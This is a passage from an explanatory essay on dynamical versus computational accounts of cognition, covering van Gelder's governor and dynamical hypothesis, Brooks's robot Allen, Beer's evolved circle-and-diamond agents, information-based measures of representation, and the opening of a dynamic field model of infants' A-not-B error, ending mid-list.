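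Bechtel has the stronger argument if the standard for representation is lenient. The angle stands for the speed, the valve mechanism uses it as a guide to the speed, and it can be wrong. If rust held the arms down while the engine raced, the valve would stay open as though the engine were slow. The wet rock at the Australian club is different, because no part of it uses its wetness as a sign of rain. On a stricter standard, the angle qualifies no better than Allen's sonar readings, since it has one use and concerns only the present. Bechtel admits that his notion is minimal and makes representations very common. For example, he finds them in yeast fermentation, where the presence of the molecule ADP carries the information that a cell needs more energy, so his notion cannot explain what is special about having a belief.

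Part of van Gelder's contrast holds even if the arms do represent the speed. Bechtel distinguishes processes that operate on representations from representations that figure in processes. The imagined computational governor stores a number and then operates on it. Watt's governor has nothing to store, because the arms move the valve as their angle changes. This suggests that van Gelder was wrong to tie representation so closely to computation, since a device can have a simple representation without calculating in steps.

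### A weak counterpart to the Turing machine

Van Gelder suggested that minds might be "more relevantly similar to the centrifugal governor" than to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a table of rules. Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, objected that the governor cannot play the same role in a theory. A Turing machine is a mathematical object that theorists have proved equivalent to other members of its class, whereas the governor is one physical device, and there is no formal way to tell which other systems are relevantly similar to it. The governor is also not a building block for models of the mind, as a simulated neuron is in connectionism, which models cognition with networks of simple connected units.

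That leaves the governor as an illustration, and Eliasmith thought connectionists had already made the points it illustrates. They had long held that very different systems can perform the same task and that cognition may be dynamical. This is fair criticism of the essay's originality, but an illustration is enough to support a conclusion about what is possible.

Eliasmith's complaint about the word "computation" is more serious. Van Gelder used it to mean the rule-governed manipulation of symbols, but many researchers use it much more broadly. Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski, for instance, define a computer as a physical device whose states cause transitions to other states. By that definition Watt's governor is a computer, so it cannot show that anything happens without computation. The argument therefore needs a narrower definition, which van Gelder supplied in 1998.

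### The dynamical hypothesis

That year van Gelder restated his view as the dynamical hypothesis, which has two parts. The *nature hypothesis* is that cognitive agents are dynamical systems. The *knowledge hypothesis* is that science can and should understand cognition in dynamical terms, using equations and the geometry of state space. Someone could accept the first and doubt the second if the equations for a brain turned out to be too complicated for anyone to understand.

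Van Gelder also narrowed the meaning of "dynamical system", which in his 1992 framework had included digital computers. A system now counts as dynamical to the extent that it is quantitative, meaning that its behaviour depends on distances between its states, and often on amounts of time as well. The governor qualifies because arms at 40 degrees move almost as they would at 41. A typical Turing machine does not, because its rules may have it respond completely differently to the letters A and B, and A is no nearer to B than to Z in any way that affects what the machine does. Its moments of time need only an order, and van Gelder remarks that one could label them with names from the New York telephone directory instead of numbers.

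Critics had said that the hypothesis was trivially true, since everything physical obeys differential equations at some level. Van Gelder replied that it concerns the highest level relevant to explaining a cognitive performance. A desktop computer's circuits are dynamical, but the level that explains how it calculates someone's tax is digital. The nature hypothesis holds that human cognition has no such digital level, apart from possible exceptions such as mental arithmetic. Even there, he warned against assuming that people who "see" numerals in their mind's eye have symbols in their heads, since imagining the Eiffel Tower does not put a picture of it there.

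The hypothesis covers only natural agents, such as people and other animals. Van Gelder said that it need not imply anything about whether digital computers could have artificial cognition. So even if the hypothesis is true, it does not show that a machine running a program cannot think.

### Four requirements, and whether Allen meets them

Van Gelder set four requirements for a digital computer, drawing on the standard philosophical account. Applying them to Allen is a good way to test whether Brooks's robots were an alternative to computation or only to central models.

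| Requirement | What it demands | Allen's controller |
|---|---|---|
| Digital states | Each variable is always clearly in one of a set of separate states | Meets it. The module Avoid is always in one of four states, and the numbers it stores are digital too |
| Discrete time | The system passes through its states in separate steps | Meets it. Each module moves from one state to the next, and the sonars report once a second |
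| Algorithm | A finite set of instructions determines each change, and the change happens because of the digital states the instructions refer to | Each module meets it, given the messages it receives |
| Interpretation | One can systematically read the states as being about something, so that the system's behaviour makes sense | At least partly meets it. The total in Integrate, for instance, gives the distance and direction travelled |

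The doubtful cases concern the robot as a whole. Allen's modules run side by side and lose messages, so no single sequence of steps describes all of them. No instruction determines which echoes will arrive next, because the room is not part of the program, but an ordinary computer also waits for input that its program does not determine. By van Gelder's tests, Allen's controller is a digital computer, or several working together.

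Allen also meets van Gelder's definition of a dynamical system. The strength of each push depends on the distance to an obstacle, so a slightly nearer person produces a slightly sharper turn. Durations also matter, because an overriding message lasts only for a set period. Van Gelder accepted that a system could be both computational and dynamical, much as an orange can be both a Valencia and expensive, but he expected this only in coincidental, contrived or trivial cases. Allen is not obviously any of these, since engineers routinely build digital controllers that steer machines by calculating with distances. As with the field of arrows and the wiring diagram, the better description depends on what one wants to explain.

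Eliasmith lists Brooks among the dynamicists and calls his creations "dynamicist robots". That label is misleading, at least for Allen, because Brooks removed the central model and the planner but kept the computation. Allen also counts against van Gelder's claim that computation, representation and a repeated sequence of steps form a package. Its lower layers compute with very little that deserves to be called representation, and the robot as a whole has no single cycle. A robot with analogue circuits, such as Grey Walter's, would be more like Watt's governor.

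### Wagging two fingers

For evidence about people, van Gelder relied heavily on a model that Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published in 1985. It describes a person wagging both index fingers from side to side at the same rate. At low speed, the person can comfortably keep up either of two patterns. In the mirror pattern, both fingers move inward and then outward. In the parallel pattern, both go left and then right, like windscreen wipers. If the person starts in the parallel pattern and speeds up, the fingers eventually slip into the mirror pattern. When the person slows down again, the fingers do not return to the parallel pattern at the speed where they left it.

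The model has one variable, φ, which is the difference in timing between the fingers as an angle. It is 0 degrees in the mirror pattern and 180 in the parallel one. In its basic form the equation is

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where a and b are positive numbers, and the ratio b/a gets smaller as the wagging gets faster. Take a = 1 and b = 0.5, for slow wagging, and suppose that the fingers have slipped slightly out of the parallel pattern, to 170 degrees. The right-hand side comes to about +0.17, so φ increases and returns to 180. For fast wagging, take b = 0.1. The right-hand side is now −0.11, so φ falls away from 180 and ends up at 0. The parallel pattern stops being an attractor when b/a drops below one quarter. The mirror pattern is an attractor at every speed, which is why nothing in the equation pushes the fingers out of it when the person slows down.

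The equation also predicts that recovery from small disturbances to the parallel pattern should become much slower shortly before the switch. With a = 1, these disturbances die away at a rate of 4b − 1, which is 1 when b is 0.5 but only 0.2 when b is 0.3. Kelso and his colleagues found this slowing in experiments. A program could also contain an instruction to change patterns above a certain speed, but the programmer would have to add the slow recovery separately, whereas in the equation it has the same cause as the switch. The observed slowing is therefore good evidence that the dynamical description captures something about how people coordinate their movements.

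Van Gelder claimed more broadly that such coordination does not depend on an inner computer sending each finger its instructions at the right moment. The model supports this claim for finger wagging, but it gives much weaker support to a theory of cognition, because wagging one's fingers requires hardly any thought. Van Gelder said he was relying on an intuitive grasp of what counts as cognitive, which makes an example from motor control seem like stronger evidence than it is.

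He also gave general arguments, the most important being that cognition happens in real time. A half-second delay can ruin a conversation or make someone miss a catch, yet symbolic models usually specify the order of steps without their timing. *The Place of Time in Cognition* argues that this objection to symbolic models fails, and that the real disagreement is about the aims of psychology and about multiple realizability, the idea that different physical systems can be in the same mental state. For example, an electronic governor that is too slow will not steady an engine, even if its calculations are correct, but a faster one running the same program will. Someone who thinks the program is what matters can therefore treat speed as a fact about the hardware, while a dynamicist thinks timing is part of the cognitive process itself. Measurements of timing alone cannot settle this disagreement.

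### What the modeller holds constant

The resting angles of 38 and 57 degrees came from treating the spindle's speed as fixed. But a governor is meant to change that speed when its arms move. A complete model needs a second equation, in which the engine's speed depends on the valve and therefore on the arms. Van Gelder gave only the general form of that equation.

The philosophers Naftali Weinberger and Colin Allen pointed out that the model treats speed as a constant in one equation and a variable in the other. They call such models hybrid. The modeller holds some quantities fixed, works out where the rest would settle, and then follows the system as those fixed quantities are allowed to vary. The governor model makes another simplification of this sort by treating the linkage between arms and valve as perfectly rigid, although real metal takes a little time to pass on a movement.

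This matters because van Gelder had argued that the governor could not be computing, since it operates so smoothly that any division into distinct manipulations would be arbitrary. Weinberger and Allen reply that smoothness is a feature of the equations, which already reflect the modeller's decisions about what to separate and what to hold fixed, so one cannot tell from the equations alone whether the system itself has useful divisions. Van Gelder may still be right about the governor, where dividing the motion into steps would serve no purpose. But the finger equation is also smooth, and its attractors divide the movement naturally into two states, mirror and parallel, with a rule for when one gives way to the other.

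Others had questioned the opposition between dynamics and computation from the start. In *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, a 1998 commentary on van Gelder, Mitchell argued that a full account of cognition will need ideas from both, and that researchers should try to understand how information-processing structures can emerge in complex dynamical systems. *Dynamics in Cognitive Science* (2004), an online notebook by a writer trained in nonlinear dynamics, likewise holds that dynamical accounts are compatible with symbol processing. If symbols can emerge from continuous change, a brain could be a dynamical system at one level and a symbol system at a higher one. The nature hypothesis would then be false for whatever that brain does with symbols, because van Gelder meant it to apply at the highest relevant level.

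### Too weak a claim

In 2023 Beer complained that the bare idea of a dynamical system is too weak to be a scientific theory, and his complaint applies to the nature hypothesis. The cooling coffee, the governor and the human brain are all dynamical systems, so calling a mind a dynamical system does not distinguish it from the coffee. Van Gelder had a partial answer: cognitive agents are dynamical systems of quite special kinds. But he left it to later research to find out which kinds, and until somebody specifies them, the hypothesis rules out very little apart from digital computation.

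Beer responded by separating the different meanings of "dynamics" and "cognition" and then sketching a more specific framework, which also draws on ideas other than dynamics. According to Gregoromichelaki and Mills (2025), in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, he recommends starting with the simplest forms of cognition and working up gradually to sophisticated behaviour. They also report that he endorses dynamical methods but doubts that cognitive systems simply *are* dynamical systems. They find this too cautious if it means treating the equations merely as useful tools. They argue that models of cognition must be dynamical because current physics and biology suggest that processes are more basic than static things. This does not answer Beer's complaint, because if everything is a process, then coffee is one too, and we still need to explain what makes some processes cognitive.

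### Belief and desire in a state space

The hypothesis leaves two options for beliefs and desires. One is to deny that they exist. Van Gelder noted that a small but influential group of dynamicists found the idea of representation unnecessary, or even a hindrance. If nothing in a person's head stands for anything, no inner state is a belief about the weather, and "she believes it will rain" is at best a handy way to predict that she will take an umbrella. The governor lends this option little support, because it is doubtful that the governor lacks representations, and because it does only one thing, while a belief about rain can affect what a person wears, says and plants.

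The other option is to redescribe beliefs and desires as patterns in a state space. Van Gelder and Robert Port wrote in 1995 that states, attractors, trajectories and other features of a dynamical system can count as representations. Eliasmith thought this undermined the case against computation, given van Gelder's claim that representation and computation usually occur together. He also asked why the governor's arms should not be representations if so many things can be.

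Desire is the easier of the two to redescribe. Van Gelder's example in 1995 was a model by Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend with linked equations for motivation, preference, consumption and action, in a world with one desirable thing. If that thing is food, motivation builds up, the agent approaches the food and eats, motivation falls, and the cycle repeats. Desire in this model is a changing quantity whose effect depends on the values of the other variables, and there is no stored instruction to get food. Van Gelder presented this as a model of high-level decision-making, but Eliasmith pointed out that every animal gets hungry and that Busemeyer and Townsend themselves described their theory in terms of computations.

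In a related model that van Gelder used in 1998, a person's attention moves among the possible gains and losses of several actions. A preference for each action builds up over time, and the person acts when one preference passes a threshold. This could describe somebody turning down a poor breakfast for the sake of a good lunch, the case that Kirsh thought simple robots could not handle. But the model takes the possible gains and losses as given. Something must first supply the information that lunch will be good, and that looks like a belief about something absent.

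Beliefs are harder because they combine. A person who believes that the lamp is on the box and that the box is in the next room can conclude that the lamp is in the next room. Symbols make this easy to explain, since a program can find "box" in both statements and join them. Van Gelder replied that dynamical systems can also have combinatorial structure, for example in the arrangement of their attractors, though he admitted that research on this had barely begun. On this account, believing that the box is in the next room might mean being in a certain region of state space. A person in that region would walk to the next room if they wanted the box, stay put if they wanted to avoid it, and say where it was if asked. A functionalist could accept this, because the region would have the causal role of a belief.

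What this implies for machines depends on how much their inner workings matter. Van Gelder held that a digital computer simulating a dynamical system is only a tool for studying it, because the computer itself changes in a different way. But an electronic governor could solve the equation for Watt's arms thousands of times a second and move a real valve accordingly. Although it would work in steps, it would steady an engine about as well as the metal arms do. If a state counts as a belief because of what it does, a digital robot could have beliefs. It could not have them if belief requires continuous change, but van Gelder gave no argument for that requirement.

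## Beer's evolved agents: walking, and telling circles from diamonds

The governor only steadies an engine, so it left open whether coupled equations could account for anything a psychologist would call perception or choice. Randall Beer used simulations to study that question. He gave small artificial creatures a body, a network of neurons and some surroundings, let an evolutionary search set the connections in the network, and then worked out how the resulting creature did its task. Beer's later complaint about the bare idea of a dynamical system does not apply to these agents, because every quantity in them has a known equation.

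Beer's starting point was close to Brooks's. In *A Biological Perspective on Autonomous Agent Design*, Beer, Chiel and Sterling argued that classical AI could not handle unconstrained interaction with the real world, while quite simple animals already have most of the properties an autonomous agent needs. They advised designers to draw directly on these animals' nervous systems. Brooks also admired insects, but he wrote his controllers by hand and insisted on real robots. Beer's creatures exist only in a computer and are embodied only in the sense that the simulation includes a body. Simulating them let him inspect and alter everything about them.

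### Agent and environment as one system

*A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction* (Beer, 1995) models an agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems. The agent's sensors make its internal changes depend on the environment's state, and its motors make the environment's changes depend on the agent. Together they form a larger system, which can have attractors that neither has alone. Beer therefore holds that the agent and environment, through their interaction, are generally jointly responsible for what the agent does.

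The framework also defines an agent as suited to its environment when the path the joint system takes through its state space satisfies a given constraint. For an animal, the constraint might be that its store of energy never runs out. The definition does not depend on what is inside the agent, so a creature with a map and one without could satisfy the same constraint equally well. The framework therefore does not by itself support either side in the dispute over representation.

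### A walking cycle shared by network and leg

Beer demonstrated the framework on a simulated six-legged insect. Each leg had a network of five neurons, three of which raised or lowered the foot and swung the leg forward or back. A sensor could feed the leg's angle to the network. The evolutionary search favoured insects that travelled further forward in a fixed time.

When the sensor worked throughout evolution, the search produced networks that could not sustain a rhythm on their own. If the leg is held still, such a network settles into a fixed state, which keeps the foot down and pushes back when the leg is well forward, and lifts the foot and swings the leg forward when it is far back. When the leg is free to move, the network never settles. Pushing carries the leg backward until, at some angle, the attractor for pushing disappears in a bifurcation, like the one that makes a fly choose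 between two targets. The network then moves toward the other attractor, the leg swings forward, and the attractor for pushing returns.

Walking is therefore a closed loop in a state space that includes both the leg's angle and the neurons' activity. The loop is an attractor of the coupled system, so an insect that stumbles soon returns to its normal stride. If a twig holds the leg back for half a second, the foot lifts later, because the leg's angle triggers the lift. A leg driven only by a timer would lift on schedule, whatever its angle.

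Beer got other results by changing the conditions of evolution. Networks that evolved without the sensor produced a rhythm by themselves. Networks that had the sensor only some of the time could walk without it, but used it to adjust their timing when it was there. So the coupled network and body produce the walking cycle together in one insect, while the network produces it mostly by itself in another. We cannot tell which is true of a given insect by watching it walk, or from the general claim that behaviour comes from coupling.

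### The equation for one neuron

The networks are continuous-time recurrent neural networks, or CTRNNs: small networks whose units change smoothly in time and feed back on one another. Each neuron i obeys the equation

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(yⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The symbols mean the following:

- yᵢ is the neuron's activation, and dyᵢ/dt is how fast it is changing.
- τᵢ is a time constant. A neuron with a large τ changes slowly.
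- wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. A positive connection excites and a negative one inhibits.
- σ turns an activation into an output between 0 and 1.
- θⱼ is a bias, which shifts the activation at which neuron j's output rises, and gⱼ is a gain, which sets how steeply it rises.
- Iᵢ is the input from a sensor, if the neuron has one.

Without connections or input, only the −yᵢ remains, and the activation decays to zero. Now suppose a single neuron excites itself through a connection of strength 8, and let τ and g be 1, θ be −4 and the input zero. If its activation is 3, the right-hand side is about −0.85, and the activation falls until it settles near 0.17. If its activation is 5, the right-hand side is about +0.85, and the activation climbs to about 7.83. The neuron has two attractors with a boundary at 4. A brief signal that pushes the activation over the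 boundary leaves the neuron in the high state after the signal has gone, so even one such neuron can retain a trace of the past.

### The falling shapes

Walking is hardly better evidence about cognition than finger wagging, so Beer turned to what he called minimally cognitive behaviour, the simplest behaviour that raises interesting questions about cognition. He introduced one such task in 1996, and *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) analyses an agent that performs it. A circle or a diamond falls from the top of a two-dimensional simulated world. The agent can only move left or right along the floor, and it has to be under a circle when it lands and well away from a diamond.

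The network has 14 neurons. Seven receive the signals of seven sensors, which look upward along rays fanned out from the body and respond more strongly to nearer objects. They feed five inner neurons, all connected to one another, and these feed two motor neurons. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, sets out the complete model. It has an equation for each neuron and two more for the world:

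dx/dt = 5 × [σ(y₁₃ + θ₁₃) − σ(y₁₄ + θ₁₄)]

dh/dt = −3

Here x is the agent's horizontal position, h is the height of the object, and neurons 13 and 14 are the motors. The difference between the motors' outputs sets the agent's speed, up to 5 units of distance per unit of time. The object always falls at a speed of 3.

An evolutionary search chose the connection strengths, biases and time constants. It scores each candidate network, keeps the better ones, copies them with small random changes, and repeats. Johnson, Philippides and Husbands, in *Active Shape Discrimination with Compliant Bodies as Reservoir Computers*, reproduced Beer's set-up closely and describe a scoring rule for it. The object starts from 24 evenly spaced positions, up to 50 units to either side. At the end of a trial, the program takes the horizontal distance between agent and object, caps it at 45, and divides by 45.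 An agent that finishes 9 units away has a distance of 0.2, so it scores 0.8 if the object was a circle and 0.2 if it was a diamond. The cap stops a network from making up for missed circles by moving very far from diamonds.

The agent's left and right halves are mirror images, so if a diamond falls exactly along the midline, both motors get the same command. The agent stays where it is and the diamond lands on it. Real animals are never perfectly symmetrical and their sensors are noisy, so a balance like this would not hold them in place for long.

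### Scanning from side to side

While the object falls, the evolved agent passes back and forth beneath it several times and ends up either underneath or off to one side. It does not look at the object and classify it before moving. The search rewarded only the final position, so this active scanning came as a surprise, and nobody could have seen it just by reading the equations. Beer set out to explain it.

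Beer first asked what the agent would do if the object kept the same position relative to it. If a circle always stayed 100 units above the agent and 20 to its right, even as the agent moved, the sensor readings would not change. The network would settle down, and the motors would settle on a constant sideways velocity, toward the object or away from it. This is like holding a governor's spindle at a fixed speed to see where its arms come to rest. Repeating the process for every relative position gives a map called the steady-state velocity field. Beer made one map for circles and another for diamonds, coloured blue where the agent would end up moving toward the object and red where it would end up moving away.

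In a real trial the object moves, and the agent's velocity is always still approaching the value on the map. To take invented numbers, suppose the agent is moving right at 4 units per unit of time when it enters a region where its steady velocity would be 4 to the left, and it closes the gap with a time constant of 5. It stops after about 3.5 units of time, about 6 units further on, and then turns back. If the region is only 4 units wide, the agent leaves it before it can turn. Beer found both overshoots and reversals, and the agent's scanning is a sequence of them. The agent ends up under a circle and away from a diamond because the maps for the two shapes have regions of different sizes in different places.

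The maps can also be used to predict how changes to the agent will affect its behavior. Shrinking the central region makes the agent avoid objects more often, whether or not it should, and expanding it into the surrounding red area makes the agent catch more of them. Beer then drew a separate map for each inner neuron. Four of these maps add up to roughly the map for the whole network, and the fifth neuron seems to play no significant part.

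### Looking for a circle detector

Someone used to symbolic AI would expect the network to contain a neuron, or a pattern across several, that registers "circle". In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, Fitzpatrick looked for one. He evolved new agents from the published description of Beer's 1996 experiment, using a population of 100 networks. After several thousand generations, he had an agent that could do the task. It first approached every object, then either stayed or moved away.

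Fitzpatrick first established that the agent was responding to width, although Beer had speculated that it might distinguish smooth shapes from pointed ones. The circle is 30 units across, but the diamond has sides 30 units long, so it looks 42.4 units wide from below. When Fitzpatrick enlarged a circle to 42.4 units, the agent fled from it, and when he shrank a diamond to a width of 30, the agent caught it. Every agent he evolved for the original task measured width in some way. He had limited success evolving agents to distinguish circles from diamonds of equal width, and the best one was not very reliable.

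He then found which sensors mattered by giving one sensor the input it would get from the opposite shape, while the others still responded to the original. For an object on the right, only two of the seven made much difference. As the agent moves under a circle, a gap in time separates these two sensors' responses, but under a diamond the responses overlap. Fitzpatrick could shift the agent's behaviour from full attraction to full avoidance by artificially changing the length of this gap. So the agent measures width by moving, as a person might judge the length of a table in the dark by walking along it.

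The search for a detector inside the network failed. Every inner neuron's activation correlated with the object's width, unsurprisingly, since the neurons are all connected, and no simple combination of them stood out. But when Fitzpatrick suddenly disturbed individual neurons, two of the five affected how the agent classified the object. Disturbing either one between about step 50 and step 100 of a 300-step trial could make the agent treat a diamond as a circle. At other times, the same disturbance had no such effect. When the object was on the left, the sensitive neurons were the mirror image of this pair.

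He concluded that the agent performs the task without a representation in the conventional sense, and that one should "call a bifurcation a bifurcation". The two neurons carry information about the object and affect the agent's behavior, but only briefly, in different places depending on the side, and in a way that can't be understood apart from the rest of the network.

These reasons are weaker than they look. A representation can be brief, and it can be in either of two places, just as a shopkeeper can write an order on either of two pads. The state of the two neurons during the sensitive period is a fair candidate by the lenient standard that counts Allen's sonar readings as representations. It is harder to say what that state would represent. The agent that flees from a wide circle is mistaken if the state stands for "diamond", but correct if it stands for "wide", in which case only the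 experimenter was wrong, for supposing that the agent was responding to shape. Evolution could not separate the two meanings, because all the diamonds the agents evolved with were wide and all the circles were narrow.

Fitzpatrick also mentions in a footnote that another of his agents did have a neuron whose activity was high for diamonds and low for circles. So evolution sometimes produces a detector for this task and sometimes does not. *Fundamental Vision-Based Navigation Algorithms* (2024) reports similar variety among networks evolved to navigate by sight, which arrived at three distinct classes of method, each with its own advantages. Analyzing one successful agent can show that a detector isn't necessary for a task, but it is weak evidence of how often evolution, or a brain, would do without one.

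### Whether the agent knows the difference

Beer's own answer was that, "in a very real sense", the network does not know a circle from a diamond. He thought the distinction appears only over time, when the network is in its particular body and in the world where it evolved. This is plausible because an object's width affects the timing of signals as the agent moves, and a network without a body has no such timing.

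De Pinedo and Noble, in *Mind/body problems?*, thought Beer had given up too much. They accept that there are no circle detectors inside the agent, but argue that there is still room for words such as "knowledge" and "meaning". In their view, knowledge is a feature of the whole coupled system, and the mind is not inside anything. They point out that Beer himself has to describe his agent as one that catches circles and avoids diamonds. Someone with only the equations would find it very hard, perhaps impossible, to see what the activity was for.

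They are right that the description is indispensable, but it does not follow that the knower is the coupled system. The agent's ability may depend on the world and still belong to the agent, just as being an aunt depends on a woman's relation to other people but is true of her and not of the family.

Clark's *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action* raised a more damaging difficulty. He asks us to imagine a child playing the same game on a screen who moves the wrong way and knows it at once, but can't stop. Adults have the same experience when they read a sign telling them not to flush a broken toilet, understand it, and flush anyway. Beer's agent can't act against its judgement in this way, because the same few neurons are responsible for both judging and moving, and nothing except its movement could count as its judgement.

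Clark thought that this also distorted Beer's account of when the agent decides. Beer counted the agent as committed only once nothing could change its response, and found that this happened very shortly before the end. But people often decide something firmly and then change their minds, sometimes without any new information, and it would be odd to say that they had never decided. Fitzpatrick tested commitment by switching the shape in mid-fall, and his agent stopped responding to the switch early, with the object still in full view. So two agents bred for almost the same task can become committed at quite different times. Neither measurement reveals a decision in Clark's sense, which would have to be separate from the movement it leads to.

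Clark argued that some factors influence action by affecting what we think or remember, and that a description treating all factors alike may hide this. He avoided saying that the brain must be special, since someone might keep track of a number on their fingers or on paper and still watch in horror as they do the wrong thing. He suspected that in an agent that really knew circles from diamonds, we would again find inner states that code for the shapes. He admitted that he might seem to be changing the standard.

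His objection is that Beer's analysis will not extend to people, which leaves the analysis of this agent intact. It also suggests an experiment in which the agent has an extra output for signalling "circle" or "diamond", a body that is slow to respond, and separate rewards for correct signals and correct movements. If the agent signalled "diamond" while its momentum carried it under one, it would have made something like a judgement in conflict with its action. An inner state that guided both the signal and the movement would be nearer to a belief than anything in Beer's network, because it would have more than one use. The child in Clark's example presumably also feels dismay, but the argument depends only on the judgement, which a machine could make whether or not it felt anything.

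Johnson and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about crediting the agent with knowledge. They replaced its inner and motor neurons with two identical networks of simulated masses and springs. The sensor signals pulled on the masses, and a weighted sum of how far the springs had stretched drove each motor. An evolutionary search found such networks that could also tell the shapes apart. They remark that one could equally well call the behaviour reflexive or minimally cognitive. A functionalist should not object to springs replacing neurons, but may well conclude that a task springs can do so easily was not a good test of knowledge.

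### Information that the sensors do not hold

The task may not require representations, because the object is in view for most of its fall and the agent can keep looking at it. Mirolli (2012), in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents*, looked again at Beer's experiment, taking a representation to be something that stands in for something else. He found none, but agents with no inner states at all could also do the task very well. A task that needs no inner state cannot show that agents manage without representations where they would be useful. When a simple change made the task more "representation-hungry", in Clark and Toribio's phrase, the agents evolved inner states that did count as representations.

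Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, tried to put a number on this. They define representation as the information that an agent's inner states hold about its environment beyond what its sensors hold at that moment. In the notation of information theory,

R = H(E : M | S)

where E is the state of the environment, M the inner state and S the state of the sensors. The formula measures, in bits, how much M tells us about E when we already know S.

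Suppose a block is equally likely to be large or small, and the agent's sensors currently show the same pattern either way. If the agent's inner state perfectly records the size from an earlier glimpse, R is 1 bit. If the record is right nine times out of ten, R is about 0.53 bits. R is zero if the inner state merely copies the sensors, as in a camera. It is also zero if the sensors already show the size, even if the agent also records it perfectly. By this measure, Allen's sonar readings represent nothing, but its running total of its own movements and Toto's map are both representations.

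Their task was a version of Beer's that requires memory. The agent has to catch blocks two units wide and avoid blocks four units wide in a world of 20 by 20 squares. The blocks fall diagonally to the left or right. The agent has only four sensors, with a two-unit blind spot in the middle. Most sensor patterns could come from either size of block. To succeed, the agent has to compare what it senses at different times and work out where the block will land.

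They evolved two kinds of controller, a conventional neural network and a network of logic gates that they call a Markov brain. Each had four sensor nodes, two motor nodes and ten inner nodes. They ran evolution 200 times for each kind, for 10,000 generations, and tested every agent on all 80 combinations of starting position, size and direction. Markov brains reached a perfect score in 18 of the 200 runs, while the best neural network got 77 of the 80 right. In both kinds, R rose with performance over the generations, but it rose further in the Markov brains. The Markov brains' movements also came to depend less on the latest sensor readings, which suggests that inner states increasingly controlled them.

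This is good evidence that a task of this kind favours inner states that carry information about what is out of view. The evidence that R explains success is more mixed. At the end of the runs, Markov brains with higher R also tended to perform better (correlation 0.55), but the neural networks showed no significant relation (−0.10). Marstaller and colleagues speculate that their neural networks were less able to form memories. Another possibility is that the agents did not use some of the information they held, since R measures what an observer who knows how to read an inner state could learn from it, whether or not the agent uses it. R also depends on which facts about the environment the experimenters count. They chose four, such as whether the block is moving left or right, and admit that the choice reflects their own view of what matters.

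The measure R captures one part of what makes something a representation. It excludes mere reactions and allows for error, since a memory can be out of date. It does not test whether the agent uses the state *as* standing for something. Testing that requires an intervention, such as Fitzpatrick's kicks, or giving one agent's memory to another, as in the experiment on blind navigators. R is also compatible with differential equations. An inner state can have a high R and be part of an attractor, which makes it hard to see representation and dynamics as competing accounts of such agents.

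Bullock (2003), in *Making Room for Representation*, asked whether a dynamical analysis might find no representations in an agent because there are none or because the method could never have found any. An analysis of a chess program in terms of colliding atoms would not find any either. He asked dynamicists to show what representations would look like from their point of view. The results of Mirolli and of Marstaller and colleagues partly answer him, since small evolved agents did develop inner states that stand for things when the task called for them. Neither result comes from maps like Beer's, however, so it remains unclear how well Beer's method would detect such states.

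### Explaining or only describing

Critics have also asked whether equations like Beer's explain anything. They usually target the finger-wagging equation, whose terms refer only to the movement and not to nerves or muscles. It provides what philosophers call a covering-law explanation, which explains an event by deducing it from a law and the circumstances. Critics worry that such a law merely summarises what happens. Dynamicists reply that it also predicts what would happen in circumstances nobody has tried. Zednik finds this insufficient, because the equation does not show why it holds or which systems it applies to.

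He argues that Beer's work is different because it describes a mechanism. A mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, describes what each does, and shows how their organisation produces the behaviour. Beer divided his system into two parts, the agent (the network and its body) and the environment. The velocity maps show how the object's relative position affects the agent's motion, and the agent's track across the maps shows how that motion changes the object's relative position. Together, these two effects produce scanning. The maps for single neurons then explain how the agent works, as a biologist explains an organ by its tissues.

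Many philosophers had thought this impossible where two things continuously affect each other. Van Gelder had said so of the governor, and Wheeler later wrote that the more such mutual influence there is, the harder it becomes to give any part a role of its own. Zednik answers that the velocity maps do give the network such a role. They record what it *would* do if its input stayed constant, which is a fact about the network even though its input never does. An experimenter can also use the maps to work out how to change the agent's behaviour, which is a common test of whether one has found a mechanism. As Zednik says, it is an open question whether the method will work for larger systems. A two-dimensional map suits an agent whose surroundings consist of a single object with a position and a height, but a map for a walker in a crowd would need many more dimensions.

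Zednik argues that the mechanism for telling circles from diamonds lies partly outside the agent, based on Carl Craver's principle that a mechanism includes whatever is relevant to the phenomenon being explained. Bechtel holds that the mechanism for mental phenomena is in the head, and that the environment supplies the conditions in which it works. They disagree partly about which phenomenon to explain. An explanation of the scanning must include the falling object, since there is no scanning unless the object moves relative to the agent, but an explanation of how the network turns sensor signals into motor commands can leave the object out. Craver's principle is compatible with both explanations, so it can't settle which of the two phenomena is the agent's perception.

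Treating the explanation as a mechanism creates a problem for dynamicists who hoped to get rid of representation. Once an analysis has divided a system into working parts, researchers can look for representations by asking whether any part produces a signal that another part uses as a guide to something else. Zednik notes that researchers had already begun to do this with Beer's agent and with a dynamical model of how infants reach for hidden toys.

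## The A-not-B error: one equation for infants' reaching and for robots

The dynamical model of how infants reach for hidden toys deals with behaviour in real children that psychologists had explained by what a child believes. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described the behaviour. An adult hides an attractive toy under a lid at place A, waits three to five seconds, and lets the infant reach for it. After several successful rounds, the adult hides the toy at B while the infant watches. Infants of eight to ten months typically reach back to A, but from about twelve months they usually search at B.

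Piaget thought that the younger infants lack the object concept, the belief that things continue to exist whether or not one sees or handles them. In his view, such an infant does not yet separate the toy from the act of finding it at A. In *The dynamics of embodiment*, Thelen, Schöner and colleagues (2001) proposed an explanation that uses no object concept. They traced the error to the ordinary processes of looking, planning, reaching and remembering, which they described with a single equation for activation that rises and falls over time.

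### A field of possible reaches

A reach has to go in some direction. Imagine the possible directions laid out along a line from left to right, with a level of activation at each point for how strongly the infant is prepared to reach that way. This is a dynamic field, and the approach built on it is called dynamic field theory. If a peak in the field gets high enough, the infant reaches in that direction. The activation u at each point obeys

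τu′ = −u + S + g(u)

Here u′ is the rate at which the activation changes. As in the equation for Beer's neurons, τ sets how slowly it changes and −u makes it decay. S is the sum of the inputs from outside the field, of which there are three:

- the task layout, a constant input at A and B because both lids are there to reach for
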